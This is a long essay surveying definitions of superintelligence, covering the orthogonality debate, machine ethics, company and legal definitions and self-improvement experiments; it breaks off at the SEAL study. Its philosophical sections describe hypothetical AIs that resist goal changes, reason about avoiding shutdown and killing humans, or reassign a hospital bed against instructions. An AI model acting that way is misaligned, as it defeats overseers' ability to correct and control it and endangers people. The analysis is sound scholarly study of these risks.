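Bostrom later developed this separation of thinking from motives into the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a mind at almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal (*The Superintelligent Will*, 2012). An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a step towards something else. The standard example is a superintelligence whose only final goal is to make paperclips. It might study metallurgy, earn money and learn what persuades people, all to make more paperclips.

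A chess engine shows the idea on a small scale. It searches through possible moves and picks the ones that lead to the highest score. If a programmer reverses the sign of the score, the same search looks for ways to lose. The search is equally powerful in both cases, and nothing in it favours winning. The word "almost" allows for exceptions, such as an agent whose goal is to be stupid.

In his 2003 paper, Bostrom also gives a reason to expect an agent's goals to last. An agent that wants X will normally avoid changing itself to want Y instead, because it sees that this would lead to less X. He uses this to argue that a friendly superintelligence would stay friendly, since a true friend also wants to keep caring. By the same reasoning, the paperclip maker would keep making paperclips.

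The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people wrongly move from this modest claim to the much stronger claim that hostile AI is likely, which needs separate evidence. That criticism is right, but the modest claim is enough to settle a definition, because a definition has to classify possible systems correctly, including ones that nobody will ever build.

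Critics also attack the modest claim. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because it assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. On this view, perception, learning and reasoning evolved to serve survival, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs to flourish. That may well be true of organisms, but it shows only that evolved intelligence comes with *some* values, and those values can be harmful to others, as a hunting wasp's are to the caterpillars it preys on.

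*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a more limited objection, rejecting the assumption that a superintelligence would have a primitive grasp of morality or of its instructions, given how much moral understanding language models already show. This counts against scenarios in which the machine destroys the world through a misunderstanding, but not against those in which it understands its instructions perfectly and pursues a different goal.

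### Whether "intelligence" changes meaning

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that ethical ability and dangerous goals are harder to combine than Bostrom supposes. They reconstruct the standard case that AI could end the human species as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
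3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

They accept both premises only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The AI in premise 1 has *general* intelligence, like a human's but greater, and humans can reflect on their goals and change them. Premise 2 is about *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find effective means to a given goal. The conclusion doesn't follow if the word changes meaning between the premises.

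Müller and Cannon think the argument cannot use one meaning of intelligence throughout. If intelligence is general in both premises, somebody has to explain why a mind far better than ours at everything could not decide, as ordinary people do, that an ambition isn't worth having. Purely instrumental intelligence doesn't work in both premises either. Existing Go programs are already superhuman in that sense, but they threaten no one because they deal only with the board, and a program would have to act beyond the game to become dangerous.

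Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary system called AlphaGo+++. In the usual story, it can work out that it could win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent, that it can't win if somebody turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet it apparently never thinks that winning by superior play is more honourable than winning by bribery, or that some things matter more than Go. Müller and Cannon call the line between these thoughts arbitrary, because a system that can widen its view enough to think of robbing a bank should also be able to question its goal.

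They consider two ways to repair the standard argument. The first is relativism, the view that no goal is better than any other, so reflection could not lead the system to a better one. The second is that the system might know what is right but have no motive to do it. They think each needs a defence that the standard argument lacks. They also accept that purely instrumental AI could do very serious damage, and that their own argument may contain a mistake.

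### Häggström's reply

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that all intelligence is instrumental, since it is hard to name any part of it that doesn't serve some goal. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goals, because otherwise it wouldn't meet the definition, and that it would act on whatever goals it ended up with. He denies only that reflection would usually change those goals.

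If the paperclip AI considered whether to preserve ecosystems instead, it would judge both goals by how many paperclips they produce. Preserving ecosystems would produce fewer, so it would keep its goal. Häggström describes an exception in which a stronger AI threatens to destroy every paperclip in sight unless the paperclip AI changes its goal, and offers to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if it does. The paperclip AI would then agree to change its goal, because doing so would leave more paperclips.

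Häggström's first answer about the thoughts that AlphaGo+++ never reaches is that a more intelligent system is *less* likely to believe something false, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. For an agent that values only winning at Go, the statement "killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal" is false, because killing them leaves the number of wins unchanged.

This answer is not very convincing, because it gives the moral words a private meaning. A superintelligence would know what people mean when they call a massacre wrong. His other answer is better. If "negative utility" means more suffering and less pleasure in the world, the system can see that the sentence is true and still react with "Yes, but so what", because it cares about Go.

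Häggström admits that this reply could fail if moral realism is correct, which is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Any sufficiently intelligent agent would also have to be able to discover the moral truths, and knowing them would have to compel it to act on them. He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order", and philosophers dispute all three parts. Someone who gave realism a 60 per cent chance, and each further condition 60 per cent assuming the earlier ones held, would give the combination about 22 per cent.

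Häggström also concedes that his defence is slightly circular, because it assumes that an AI can have a stable final goal. Bostrom's 2003 version likewise applies only to systems with a clearly identified top goal, and he noted that people, with their competing drives, may not have one. It isn't clear that language models have one either. If a system's aims were as muddled as a person's, moral reflection might change them quite a lot.

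All three writers think a superintelligence could reason about ethics, but they disagree about whether this would change its behaviour. A definition should include the ability to reason about ethics without specifying how a superintelligence would behave.

### Consequences for threat models

A threat model is an account of what could cause harm and how. Requiring good conduct in the definition of superintelligence would ruin most threat models that use the word. A system might plan better than any general staff, design new pathogens, and continue despite understanding exactly why people object. If superintelligence had to be ethical by definition, this system wouldn't qualify, and its developer could escape a treaty banning superintelligence by proving that the system behaved badly. The claim that superintelligence would never harm us would be true, but it wouldn't reassure anyone because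 it would exclude systems like this one.

Requiring ethical *understanding* is much less of a problem, since a system that manipulates people successfully probably already understands their moral views. But it works better as one ability among many than as a strict condition, because a machine that understood ethics poorly and surpassed everyone at nearly everything else would still be worth worrying about.

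The word "wisdom", which Bostrom used in 1998, can hide the difference between an ability and a disposition. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) separates intelligence, which means optimising within an accepted goal, from wisdom, which includes asking whether the goal is worth pursuing at all. Being able to ask that question fits in a threshold definition as an ability, but dropping the goal when the answer is no is a disposition. A definition that requires "wisdom" without specifying which is meant may make good conduct a requirement without saying so.

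Ethical AI may turn out to be fairly easy to build. In *Ethical guidelines for a superintelligence*, Davis (2015) disputes Bostrom's view that giving a machine ethical behaviour is an especially difficult problem. If Davis is right, most superintelligences might behave well. That would be a welcome discovery about engineering, but people could make it only if the definition of superintelligence didn't already settle whether superintelligences are ethical.

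Good judgement might not make a system safe for humans anyway. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral realism is true, an AI that is a genuine moral agent will adopt the objective values whether or not its designers want it to. Häggström describes an extreme case, which he takes from Bostrom. If the true morality says to maximise pleasure and nothing else, a perfectly moral superintelligence might convert all available matter into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are very inefficient at this, so it would replace us. (Bostrom's suggested compromise was to leave us the Milky Way.)

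### What "better than human" means in ethics

To apply a threshold to ethics, testers need some way to tell whose moral judgement is better, which is much harder than telling who is better at chess or arithmetic.

If moral realism is true, ethical questions have right answers, and a machine could know more of them than we do. But testers would have to recognise those answers. A candidate who condemned slavery outright would have lost marks on an ethics exam in 1700 if the examiners had compared answers with the majority view of respectable Europeans. Any test that rewards agreement with people has this problem, which grows as the system improves. Mathematics mostly avoids it because people can check proofs they could never have found.

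Because people disagree about ethics, Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, thought that the most convincing evidence of a robot's competence would be justifications at least as persuasive as those of good human decision-makers. Judging a machine by its justifications seems sensible if it has roughly human ability, but it is risky for a superintelligence, because a system that is superhuman at persuasion could produce a compelling justification for almost anything.

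Anti-realists hold that there are no moral truths independent of what people value, but they can still say that some judgements are better than others. Häggström, for example, is very sceptical of realism but argues about ethics almost daily. A judgement can rest on false beliefs, contradict the person's other judgements, or ignore a consequence that the person would have minded. A machine could beat every human at avoiding such mistakes. *AI as IA* discusses a proposal for a moral adviser that starts from the user's stated values and works out what they imply. Such an adviser could be superhuman at moral reasoning without being superintelligent in general. It might give opposite advice to two users with opposite values, and the advice could be excellent in both cases.

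The difficulty comes when people's values still conflict after everyone knows the facts and has thought carefully. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that a friendly superintelligence should aim at what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster", to the extent that our wishes would then converge. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) objects that this treats moral disagreement as the result of misunderstanding, too little time to think, or impulses that our better selves would reject. If some disagreements would remain without those causes, an anti-realist can say that a system judges better by one group's standards or another's. "Better than all humans" would then have no single meaning on those questions, though it would still have one on the many questions where people's standards agree.

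### What "autonomous" ethical decisions are

When a popular account has a machine making ethical decisions on its own, it could mean any of several things. Moor distinguished four kinds of ethical agent:

- An **ethical impact agent** has effects that are good or bad for people. Even a digital watch qualifies if it gets its owner to appointments on time.
- An **implicit ethical agent** has ethical considerations built into its design. A cash machine checks the customer's balance and pays out the right amount.
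- An **explicit ethical agent** can identify what is ethically relevant in many different situations, and work out a reasonable resolution when principles conflict.
- A **full ethical agent** can do this too, and also has consciousness, intentionality and free will, as a normal adult does.

The popular phrase suggests at least an explicit agent. A cash machine is autonomous in one sense, because it operates all night without supervision, but it doesn't deliberate. A superintelligence would need to be able to reason about ethics as an explicit agent does, though it might not use that ability to decide what to do. It wouldn't need to be a full agent. Moor saw no reason why competence should require consciousness or free will, since a chess computer plays well without either.

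*Artificial intelligence as a moral agent* (Czyszczoń, 2025) classifies most AI applications, including self-driving cars and content filters, as implicit agents because their ethical behaviour consists of built-in safety constraints. Language models are harder to classify. They can discuss a conflict between two principles that no programmer anticipated, and Moor allowed that a machine might acquire ethical knowledge through neural network training. He also thought the difference between implicit and explicit agents might sometimes be a matter of degree.

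In *Meta-ethics and AI*, Lu (2026) sets a stricter standard for what he calls AI's *own* ethics. The system must derive its moral principles for itself, intend to act on them, and revise them when it finds inconsistencies, but it need not be conscious. Lu says current language models don't qualify because their principles come from their designers and their training. But people get most of their principles from parents and neighbours, so a principle's origin can't settle whether it is someone's own. The ability to revise it seems more important.

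Lu supports his standard by comparing two game-playing programs. Observers attributed Deep Blue's chess to brute calculation and human-made rules, but they credited AlphaGo with real insight into Go once professionals began to study its new moves. The comparison is less helpful for ethics. Players could tell that AlphaGo's strange moves were good because it won, but no such result would show whether a machine's strange new moral principle was good.

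### Allocating a hospital bed

Suppose a hospital has one free intensive-care bed and two patients who need it. A system estimates the following (the figures are invented).

| Patient | Survival without the bed | Survival with the bed | Gain in chance of survival | Further years of life if they survive | Expected years gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 30% | 80% | 50 points | 12 | 6 |
| Younger | 60% | 90% | 30 points | 50 | 15 |

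Giving the bed to the older patient saves more lives on average. Giving it to the younger one saves more years of life.

**Knowing** covers the estimates and the moral considerations. A system could be far better than any doctor at predicting survival. It could also know that the two aims conflict here and that some people think counting years of life is unfair to old people. It could know what each patient would say about it. If there is a correct answer, it might know that answer too.

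What a system chooses depends on what it is trying to achieve. If its owner has set it to maximise revenue, it may choose to save the patient with the better insurance, even if it can write an excellent essay on why insurance shouldn't decide who lives. Its knowledge would be no worse than that of a system that chose well.

The hospital decides whether a system is **authorised to choose**. It could let a simple program assign beds in order of arrival or use a highly capable system only as an adviser. An agent that reassigned the bed against instructions would have chosen without authority, even if it had picked the right patient.

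Knowing the right decision bears on whether a system is superintelligent, but having the authority to make it does not. Moor also separated competence from authority. He argued that a robot might be competent to decide what a person should eat, and that person could still reasonably insist on deciding for herself. Delegating decisions can also create what Czyszczoń calls a "responsibility gap", in which a learning system acts unpredictably and it is hard to say who is to blame. Moor's answer was that people could repair or reprogram a faulty robot. This would help later patients, but it would not settle who is accountable to the family of a patient already harmed.

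Moor nevertheless thought that a machine should sometimes get the authority, for example in disaster relief. He called the human effort after Hurricane Katrina "dangerously incompetent", and suggested that a robot might decide whom to help first more competently and fairly. The robot would only have to do that one job better than the people otherwise in charge, so it could be far from superintelligent.

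## Definitions in reference works, company statements and law

People usually come across the word "superintelligence" in an online explainer, a company announcement or a news story about a bill. These texts rarely include arguments for their definitions, so they are good evidence of how people use the word but rather poor evidence of which abilities a superintelligence would need.

### Reference works

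In an explainer for IBM, Mucci and Stryker (2023) define artificial superintelligence as software with "an intellectual scope beyond human intelligence" and thinking skills more advanced than any human's. They expect it to improve itself as it learns, and they count writing and debugging programs among its benefits. They also list AI-generated code among the technologies that might lead to it. They don't mention emotional skill, and they mention ethics only as something that would be hard to program because no moral code is accepted by everyone.

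TechTarget, a publisher for IT professionals, sets a stricter standard. Under its definition, a superintelligence could perform "any cognitive function better than a human", would have social skills, and could improve its own intelligence. Of these reference works, TechTarget comes closest to the popular picture, but its standard doesn't include coding or ethics. It lists coding both as a benefit of superintelligence and as a technology that might help people build one, and it lists ethics among the dangers.

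TechTarget also lists consciousness, self-awareness and fine motor skills among the capabilities of AGI, and says that a superintelligence has all the capabilities of AGI. Read literally, this would exclude a machine that could outthink everyone but lacked fine motor skills, which the writers probably didn't intend.

EBSCO, a research database company, defines superintelligence in its encyclopedia entry as a general intelligence that vastly exceeds the smartest human mind. The definition does not include self-learning, coding, or emotional or ethical judgement. The entry does suggest that machine superintelligence would eventually have to master self-replication, which is different from self-improvement.

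All three reference works discuss danger separately from the definition, so a reader could accept any of the definitions and still expect superintelligence to be harmless. The works differ on what "strong AI" means. Mucci and Stryker use it to mean AGI, EBSCO uses it to mean superintelligence, and TechTarget applies it to both. A claim that a company is close to strong AI is therefore ambiguous unless the writer defines the term.

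### Company statements

In July 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a letter about "personal superintelligence". He described an AI that would know its users well and help them pursue their goals, such as being a better friend. He also wrote that Meta's systems had begun to improve themselves, though slowly, and that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns. He didn't specify in the letter how capable the AI would have to be. On a call with investors the same day, he defined superintelligence as AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way, which is even stricter than Bostrom's "virtually all domains".

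The letter and the investor call describe quite different things. An assistant that remembered birthdays and suggested good presents might make someone a better friend without surpassing human intelligence in any way. The word "personal" describes whom the system would serve, not how intelligent it would be.

Microsoft's term is "humanist superintelligence". Mustafa Suleyman, who runs the company's AI division, used it in a November 2025 essay for very advanced AI that always serves people. He favoured systems with limited autonomy that work mostly in particular fields, such as a "medical superintelligence" for diagnosis. He also asked how anyone could contain a system designed to keep getting smarter.

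Suleyman uses "superintelligence" for a narrower kind of system than Bostrom, who would call a superhuman diagnostician domain-specific. Suleyman also makes good conduct a requirement, which does little harm here because the word "humanist" describes the kind of system Microsoft wants to build and allows for other kinds.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested on the company's podcast in June 2025 that a system would be superintelligent, almost by definition, if it could discover new science by itself or greatly increase people's ability to do so.

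The second half of this criterion is easy to meet. Telescopes, for example, greatly increased astronomers' ability to make discoveries, and Galileo couldn't have found Jupiter's moons without one. Altman presumably had much more than this in mind, but he gave no way to measure how much is enough. The first half is far more demanding because the machine has to make the discoveries itself. But a system could make discoveries in chemistry and still be very bad at negotiating a lease, so meeting the criterion would be evidence of superintelligence under a threshold definition, but not proof.

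### A campaign statement and a draft treaty

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a petition that sets the threshold for superintelligence at outperforming all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. It calls for a prohibition on development until two conditions are met. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives these as wide agreement among scientists that the work will be safe and under control, and firm public support. The petition lists dangers, up to human extinction, as reasons for the prohibition rather than as part of the definition.

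Scher and colleagues at MIRI drafted an agreement to show what such a prohibition could look like. Their introduction describes superintelligence as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". The agreement's legal definition instead covers any AI whose cognitive performance is so far beyond that of humans that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

A system could meet one definition without meeting the other. If it were superhuman at strategy, hacking and biology but no better than people at writing novels, it could meet the legal definition but not the one in the introduction. A system substantially better than any person at everything might still lose a war against all of humanity, in which case it would meet the introduction's definition but not the legal one.

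A consequence definition suits the purpose of the agreement, which is to prevent a catastrophe, but it would be very hard to enforce. Inspectors can't safely test whether a system is able to destroy humanity, and by the time they had clear evidence it might be too late. Scher and colleagues therefore base their main restrictions on the amount of computation used in training, which they measure in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations:

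- Below 10^22 FLOP, developers need no approval.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, they need approval and monitoring.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, new training is illegal.

The agreement would also ban groups of advanced AI chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s outside monitored facilities. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations per second. Sixteen of them running at full speed would reach 10^22 operations in about a week and 10^24 in about two years, so secretly training a large model on a permitted group of chips would be very slow.

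These limits cover many systems that nobody would call superintelligent. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four times the amount at which the ban begins. They chose a low limit because nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous abilities. They also want to stop progress before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research. They are concerned about self-improvement as a route to superintelligence, though neither definition includes it.

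### Two bills in the US Congress

A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the US Senate on 29 September 2025, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, does include self-modification in its definition. An AI is an "artificial superintelligence" if it has all of the following characteristics, or if someone could easily modify it to have them:

1. It can enable software or a device to operate autonomously and effectively for long periods in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
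2. It can enable software or a device to match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks, including ones related to decision-making, learning and adaptive behaviour.
3. It can enable software or a device to "potentially exhibit the capacity" to change or improve itself without human help, in ways that "could plausibly" let it escape human control.

The list doesn't mention coding, emotions or ethics. Decision-making could include ethical decisions, but it could equally mean choosing a delivery route.

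This is a low bar in one respect, because a system only has to *match* humans across *most* domains, which is closer to the usual meaning of AGI. The third characteristic is also vague, since "potentially" and "could plausibly" make it easier to meet. A cautious lawyer might apply it to any agent that can edit its own harness.

A rough definition is good enough here because little in the bill depends on it beyond what a report to Congress should discuss. The bill's duties fall on developers of "advanced" systems, those trained with more than 10^26 operations. These developers would have to take part in a federal testing programme, and those that refused would pay at least $1 million a day. The programme would then advise Congress on whether such systems might become superintelligent and what to do if so, including possible nationalisation.

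The definition of superintelligence matters much more in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September 2026, because the bill would permanently prohibit superintelligence. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had set safety rules. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press article, reports that some violations would carry penalties of up to 20 years in prison and that the bill's prospects in Congress are poor.

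In a release from his office earlier that month, Sen. Bernie Sanders proposed banning "systems that humanity cannot fully control". Casar, a fellow sponsor, added that AI companies already had models too powerful to control properly, which suggests that the ban might cover existing systems.

The definition in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary by Sanders and Casar, covers AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. It also covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

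The sponsors changed the wording before they unveiled the bill. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, the bill now defines a superintelligence as an AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains", or one that could destroy or disempower humanity.

The change from "match or exceed" to "exceeds" narrows the ban considerably. Suppose a system is as good as a typical adult at 70 per cent of cognitive tasks and worse at the rest. The early wording would arguably ban it, because 70 per cent is surely a broad range, but the later wording wouldn't, because the system doesn't exceed human performance at anything. Today's language models already match people across a fairly broad range of tasks, so the early wording might have made existing products illegal.

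Neither version specifies the human baseline. Exceeding an average adult across most domains is far easier than exceeding the best specialist in each, and the difference matters to developers, who could face 20 years in prison. The word "or" adds uncertainty, because a system that fell short of the threshold could still be illegal if it was dangerous enough. The second test makes sense for a safety law, since an AI could threaten people without surpassing them at most things. But it shares the draft treaty's problem of how to establish that a system could disempower humanity before it does.

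Common Dreams also reports that Casar told journalists the bill targets recursive self-improvement. The quoted definition doesn't include self-improvement, so the bill would presumably have to address it in a separate provision.

### Executive Order 14434

Six days after Sanders and Casar unveiled their ban on superintelligence, President Donald Trump applied the term to the whole field of AI in Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents, though they don't have to change old ones.

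Under the order, whose full text appeared in the Hindustan Times, the new term means "the technologies and systems encompassed by the term 'artificial intelligence'" in existing law. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that this law defines AI as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments, for objectives that humans have set. Spam filters and programs that suggest films fit this definition, which doesn't compare the system with people.

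Trump explained the change by saying that the word "artificial" makes intelligence "sound fake". The Hindustan Times describes it as an attempt to improve public opinion of AI, and cites a poll in which 71 per cent of people preferred stricter guardrails. Common Dreams infers from his remarks that he didn't know the word already had a specific meaning.

The two meanings are already causing confusion. Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would "only encourage superintelligence". Casar replied that experts were warning that superintelligence could kill countless people. Trump may have been talking about AI in general, while Casar was talking about systems that surpass humanity, so they may not have been disagreeing about the same thing, although they do disagree about regulation. A federal report on "SI in hospitals" could well be about ordinary software for reading X-rays.

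The order gives the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose a new legal definition that reflects the capabilities in the order's opening section. That section refers to technologies that amplify human ingenuity and unlock new forms of creativity, but it sets no threshold and doesn't mention self-learning, coding or ethics. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, points out that the order doesn't require anyone to publish the proposal, and that only Congress can change the statute. No text appears to have been published as of November 2026. If Congress adopted a new definition, it could change the scope of every law that relies on the old one.

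Trump has also announced that the US Securities and Exchange Commission will require the term "super intelligence". *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, quotes his post that the commission's chairman, Paul Atkins, "will soon be making that term mandatory". The post is not a rule, and neither the White House nor the commission immediately gave details.

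The commission could issue guidance or question companies about the wording of their filings. A binding requirement would probably need a formal rulemaking with a cost-benefit analysis, and companies might challenge it in court as compelled speech. If it took effect, a company that sells automatic translation might have to describe its product to investors as super intelligence.

### The texts compared

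The table shows how each text treats the three popular capabilities, whether it compares the system with humans, and whether it mentions danger.

| Text | Self-learning or self-improvement | Coding | Emotional or ethical judgement | Threshold | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mucci and Stryker (IBM) | Self-improvement | As a benefit and a building block | Ethics, as hard to program | More advanced than any human | Yes |
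| TechTarget | Self-improvement | As a benefit and a building block | Social skills; ethics, as hard to program | Better than a human at any cognitive function | Yes |
| EBSCO | Only as a theory of what might follow | No | No | Vastly beyond the smartest human | Yes |
| Future of Life Institute | No | No | No | All humans, on essentially all tasks | Yes |
| Zuckerberg (Meta) | Self-improvement | No | Helping users to be better friends | Every way, on the investor call only | Yes |
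| Suleyman (Microsoft) | Continued improvement, as a risk | No | Must serve people | None across all tasks | Yes |
| Altman (OpenAI) | No | No | No | None; uses scientific discovery | Not in the criterion |
| Scher and colleagues | Automated AI research, as a route | No | No | All cognitive tasks, in the introduction | In the legal definition |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Learning and self-modification | No | Decision-making in general | Match or exceed humans in most domains | In the definition |
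| Sanders–Casar bill, as unveiled | In Casar's remarks | No | No | Exceed humans in most domains | In the definition |
| Executive Order 14434 | No | No | No | None | No |

None of these texts requires all three capabilities by name. Coding has the weakest support, since none of the definitions requires it, and the IBM and TechTarget explainers treat it as a use for a superintelligence or a step towards building one. Self-improvement has the strongest support, but the writers mean different things by it, such as rewriting one's own software or learning a new job by doing it. A system that can do one of these may not be able to do the other.

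Only the draft treaty and the two bills include danger in the definition itself. They are meant to prevent harm, so it makes sense for them to define superintelligence partly by the harm it could do.

### An imaginary system called Lemma

Suppose a company builds a system called Lemma. It proves theorems that no mathematician could prove and writes better software than any team of programmers. It does most other office work about as well as an ordinary professional. It can work unattended for a week by keeping notes, but its weights never change, so it makes the same beginner's mistakes in every new job. Its ethical choices are usually sensible but occasionally appalling.

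Under the executive order, federal agencies would call Lemma "Super Intelligence", but they would also use that term for a spam filter. Altman would probably call Lemma superintelligent too, because people could not have discovered its theorems on their own.

The Future of Life Institute, EBSCO and TechTarget would not call Lemma superintelligent. Their definitions, like the one Zuckerberg gave investors, require superiority over a far wider range than mathematics and code. Lemma probably fails Mucci and Stryker's definition for the same reason. Mucci and Stryker, like TechTarget, also expect self-improvement. Lemma is a borderline case there, because it can't permanently retain what it learns but might write the training code for a better successor.

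Suleyman might well accept Lemma as a mathematical superintelligence, by analogy with his medical superintelligence. To be *humanist*, it would have to remain in the service of people, which seems doubtful because it sometimes makes appalling choices. The company might keep it in their service by restricting it to proofs and programs that people check before using.

Lemma would be illegal under the early summary of the Sanders–Casar bill because it matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. The threshold in the later wording wouldn't cover it, because Lemma exceeds people in only two fields and matches them elsewhere. Prosecutors could still argue that thousands of copies of a superhuman programmer could disable power grids and disempower humanity. The draft treaty raises the same question about destroying humanity rather than disempowering it, and experts would probably disagree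 about the answer. Inspectors wouldn't have to settle it, because training Lemma would almost certainly have taken more than 10^24 FLOP.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill's definition is the hardest to apply to Lemma. Lemma can work alone for long periods and might be able to rewrite its own harness. It also matches people in most domains, but the bill lists learning as one of the abilities, and Lemma is much worse at learning than a person. A court would have to decide whether that one weakness is enough to exclude it. Even if it is, Lemma would qualify if its developers could easily add lasting learning.

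Lemma's poor ethical choices affect only Suleyman's verdict. Under all the other definitions, it would get the same result if it behaved perfectly.

### Whether definitions serve their authors' interests

The verdict on Lemma depends heavily on who wrote the definition, so authors may be choosing definitions that suit them. Aguilera Briones (2026) makes this charge about AGI in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, and most of it applies to superintelligence as well. The paper argues that whoever sets the criterion decides when people can say that AGI has arrived. Such an announcement can raise a company's valuation, trigger or delay regulation, and change government spending on research. AI companies have a stake in the answer, and each uses a definition that fits its own plans.

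OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft gave the two companies different rights once OpenAI reached AGI. The Information reported in December 2024 that they had defined AGI as a system able to generate about $100 billion in profits. This definition was useful for settling a contract, but it has very little to do with matching human ability.

Aguilera Briones compares interested parties' definitions, without concluding that they are false, to a safety standard written by the firm that has to follow it. Such a standard might be technically sound but still needs an independent check. Aguilera Briones proposes asking who wrote a definition, who gains from it, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders can verify this, and who can change it later.

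The paper also applies several types of definition to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passed under definitions based on task performance but failed under those based on human psychology or on how efficiently a system learns. Under definitions based on replacing workers, it could not be judged without evidence from the labour market. Aguilera Briones acknowledges having chosen and scored the definitions alone, so others might score them differently. But the basic result is plausible, and Lemma shows the same pattern.

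It is often hard to tell which definition would serve a company's interests, because the same company might prefer a low bar for superintelligence when it wants to impress investors and a high one when it wants to keep its products outside a ban. Campaigners also have interests, as Scher and colleagues want a ban, and few people would object to banning something defined by its ability to destroy humanity. An author's motives are therefore a reason to check a definition carefully, but not a way to tell whether it is good.

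The main reply to the charge is that different purposes need different definitions. In 1893, the US Supreme Court ruled that tomatoes were vegetables for import duty, although botanists call them fruit. Neither classification was wrong, because customs officials needed a rule that matched how people bought and ate tomatoes, while botanists classify plants by how they grow. In the same way, a criminal law needs a test that developers can apply before they build anything, but a researcher studying the limits of intelligence can use a definition that nobody can measure. Aguilera Briones accepts much of this, and draws on the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's idea of replacing a vague everyday concept with a more precise one suited to a particular purpose.

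This defence works well for the draft treaty, whose definition by consequences suits its aim, and for a research definition that compares systems with whole scientific fields. It works less well for the executive order, where the new name is meant to make people feel better about AI and does so by associating it with a much more impressive technology. It also doesn't excuse a company that meets an easy definition and then announces "superintelligence" to people who know only the hard one. A customs officer who calls a tomato a vegetable misleads nobody, because everyone can see the tomato, but investors usually can't examine an AI system for themselves, so they have to rely on the word.

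## Experiments on systems that learn and improve themselves

Of the three popular capabilities, self-improvement has the strongest support in published definitions. But people use "self-learning" and "self-improvement" to mean at least five different processes, and a system that does one of them very well may be unable to do the others.

### Five kinds of self-learning

| Kind | What changes | What is lost when the session ends |
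|---|---|---|
| Self-play in training | The weights, before release | Nothing, because the developers save the trained weights |
| Learning within one conversation | The text in the context window | Everything |
| Saved notes or memory | Files outside the model | Whatever the notes leave out |
| Lasting changes to weights | The weights, after the original training | Nothing, though the change may damage older skills |
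| Improving the process that builds the next model | Training code, training data or design | Nothing, but the current model is no better than before |

Suppose a language model keeps writing dates in the American order for a British client. If the client corrects it, the correction lasts until the conversation ends, and a saved note would carry it into the next one. Further training could make the model use British dates without a note. An AI could also filter American dates out of the training data for the next model, which would improve that model but leave the current one unchanged.

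Notes can replace lasting learning for some tasks but not others. A person with no long-term memory could look up clients' names in a notebook, but couldn't become a good violinist by reading notes about the violin. An AI agent has an advantage over that person because it can also save working programs, which it can run without practice.

### Self-play in AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, from 2017, is the classic case of self-play. An earlier version of AlphaGo had begun by studying the games of strong human players. AlphaGo Zero began with random weights and the rules of Go, and improved as follows:

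1. A neural network takes in a board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. At first these are guesses.
2. The program plays a game against itself. Before each move it uses the network to explore 1,600 possible continuations, which usually turns up a better move than the network's first guess.
3. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner.
4. Training adjusts the weights so that the network's first guesses come closer to the moves the search preferred, and its estimates come closer to the actual result.
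5. The better network then guides a better search in the next game.

After three days and about 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games out of 100 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

Go suits this method unusually well. Its rules are complete, so a program can simulate the result of any move exactly, and every game has a definite winner, so nobody has to judge who played better. If two copies of a chatbot practised marriage counselling on each other, no rule would determine which gave the better advice. Mathematics and programming are closer to Go, since software can check a formal proof or run a program's tests.

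### SEAL: a model that writes its own training data

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, tried to get a language model to make lasting changes to its own weights. They compare their system, SEAL, to a student who rewrites a textbook chapter as notes before an exam. In their main experiment, SEAL learns facts from a short passage:

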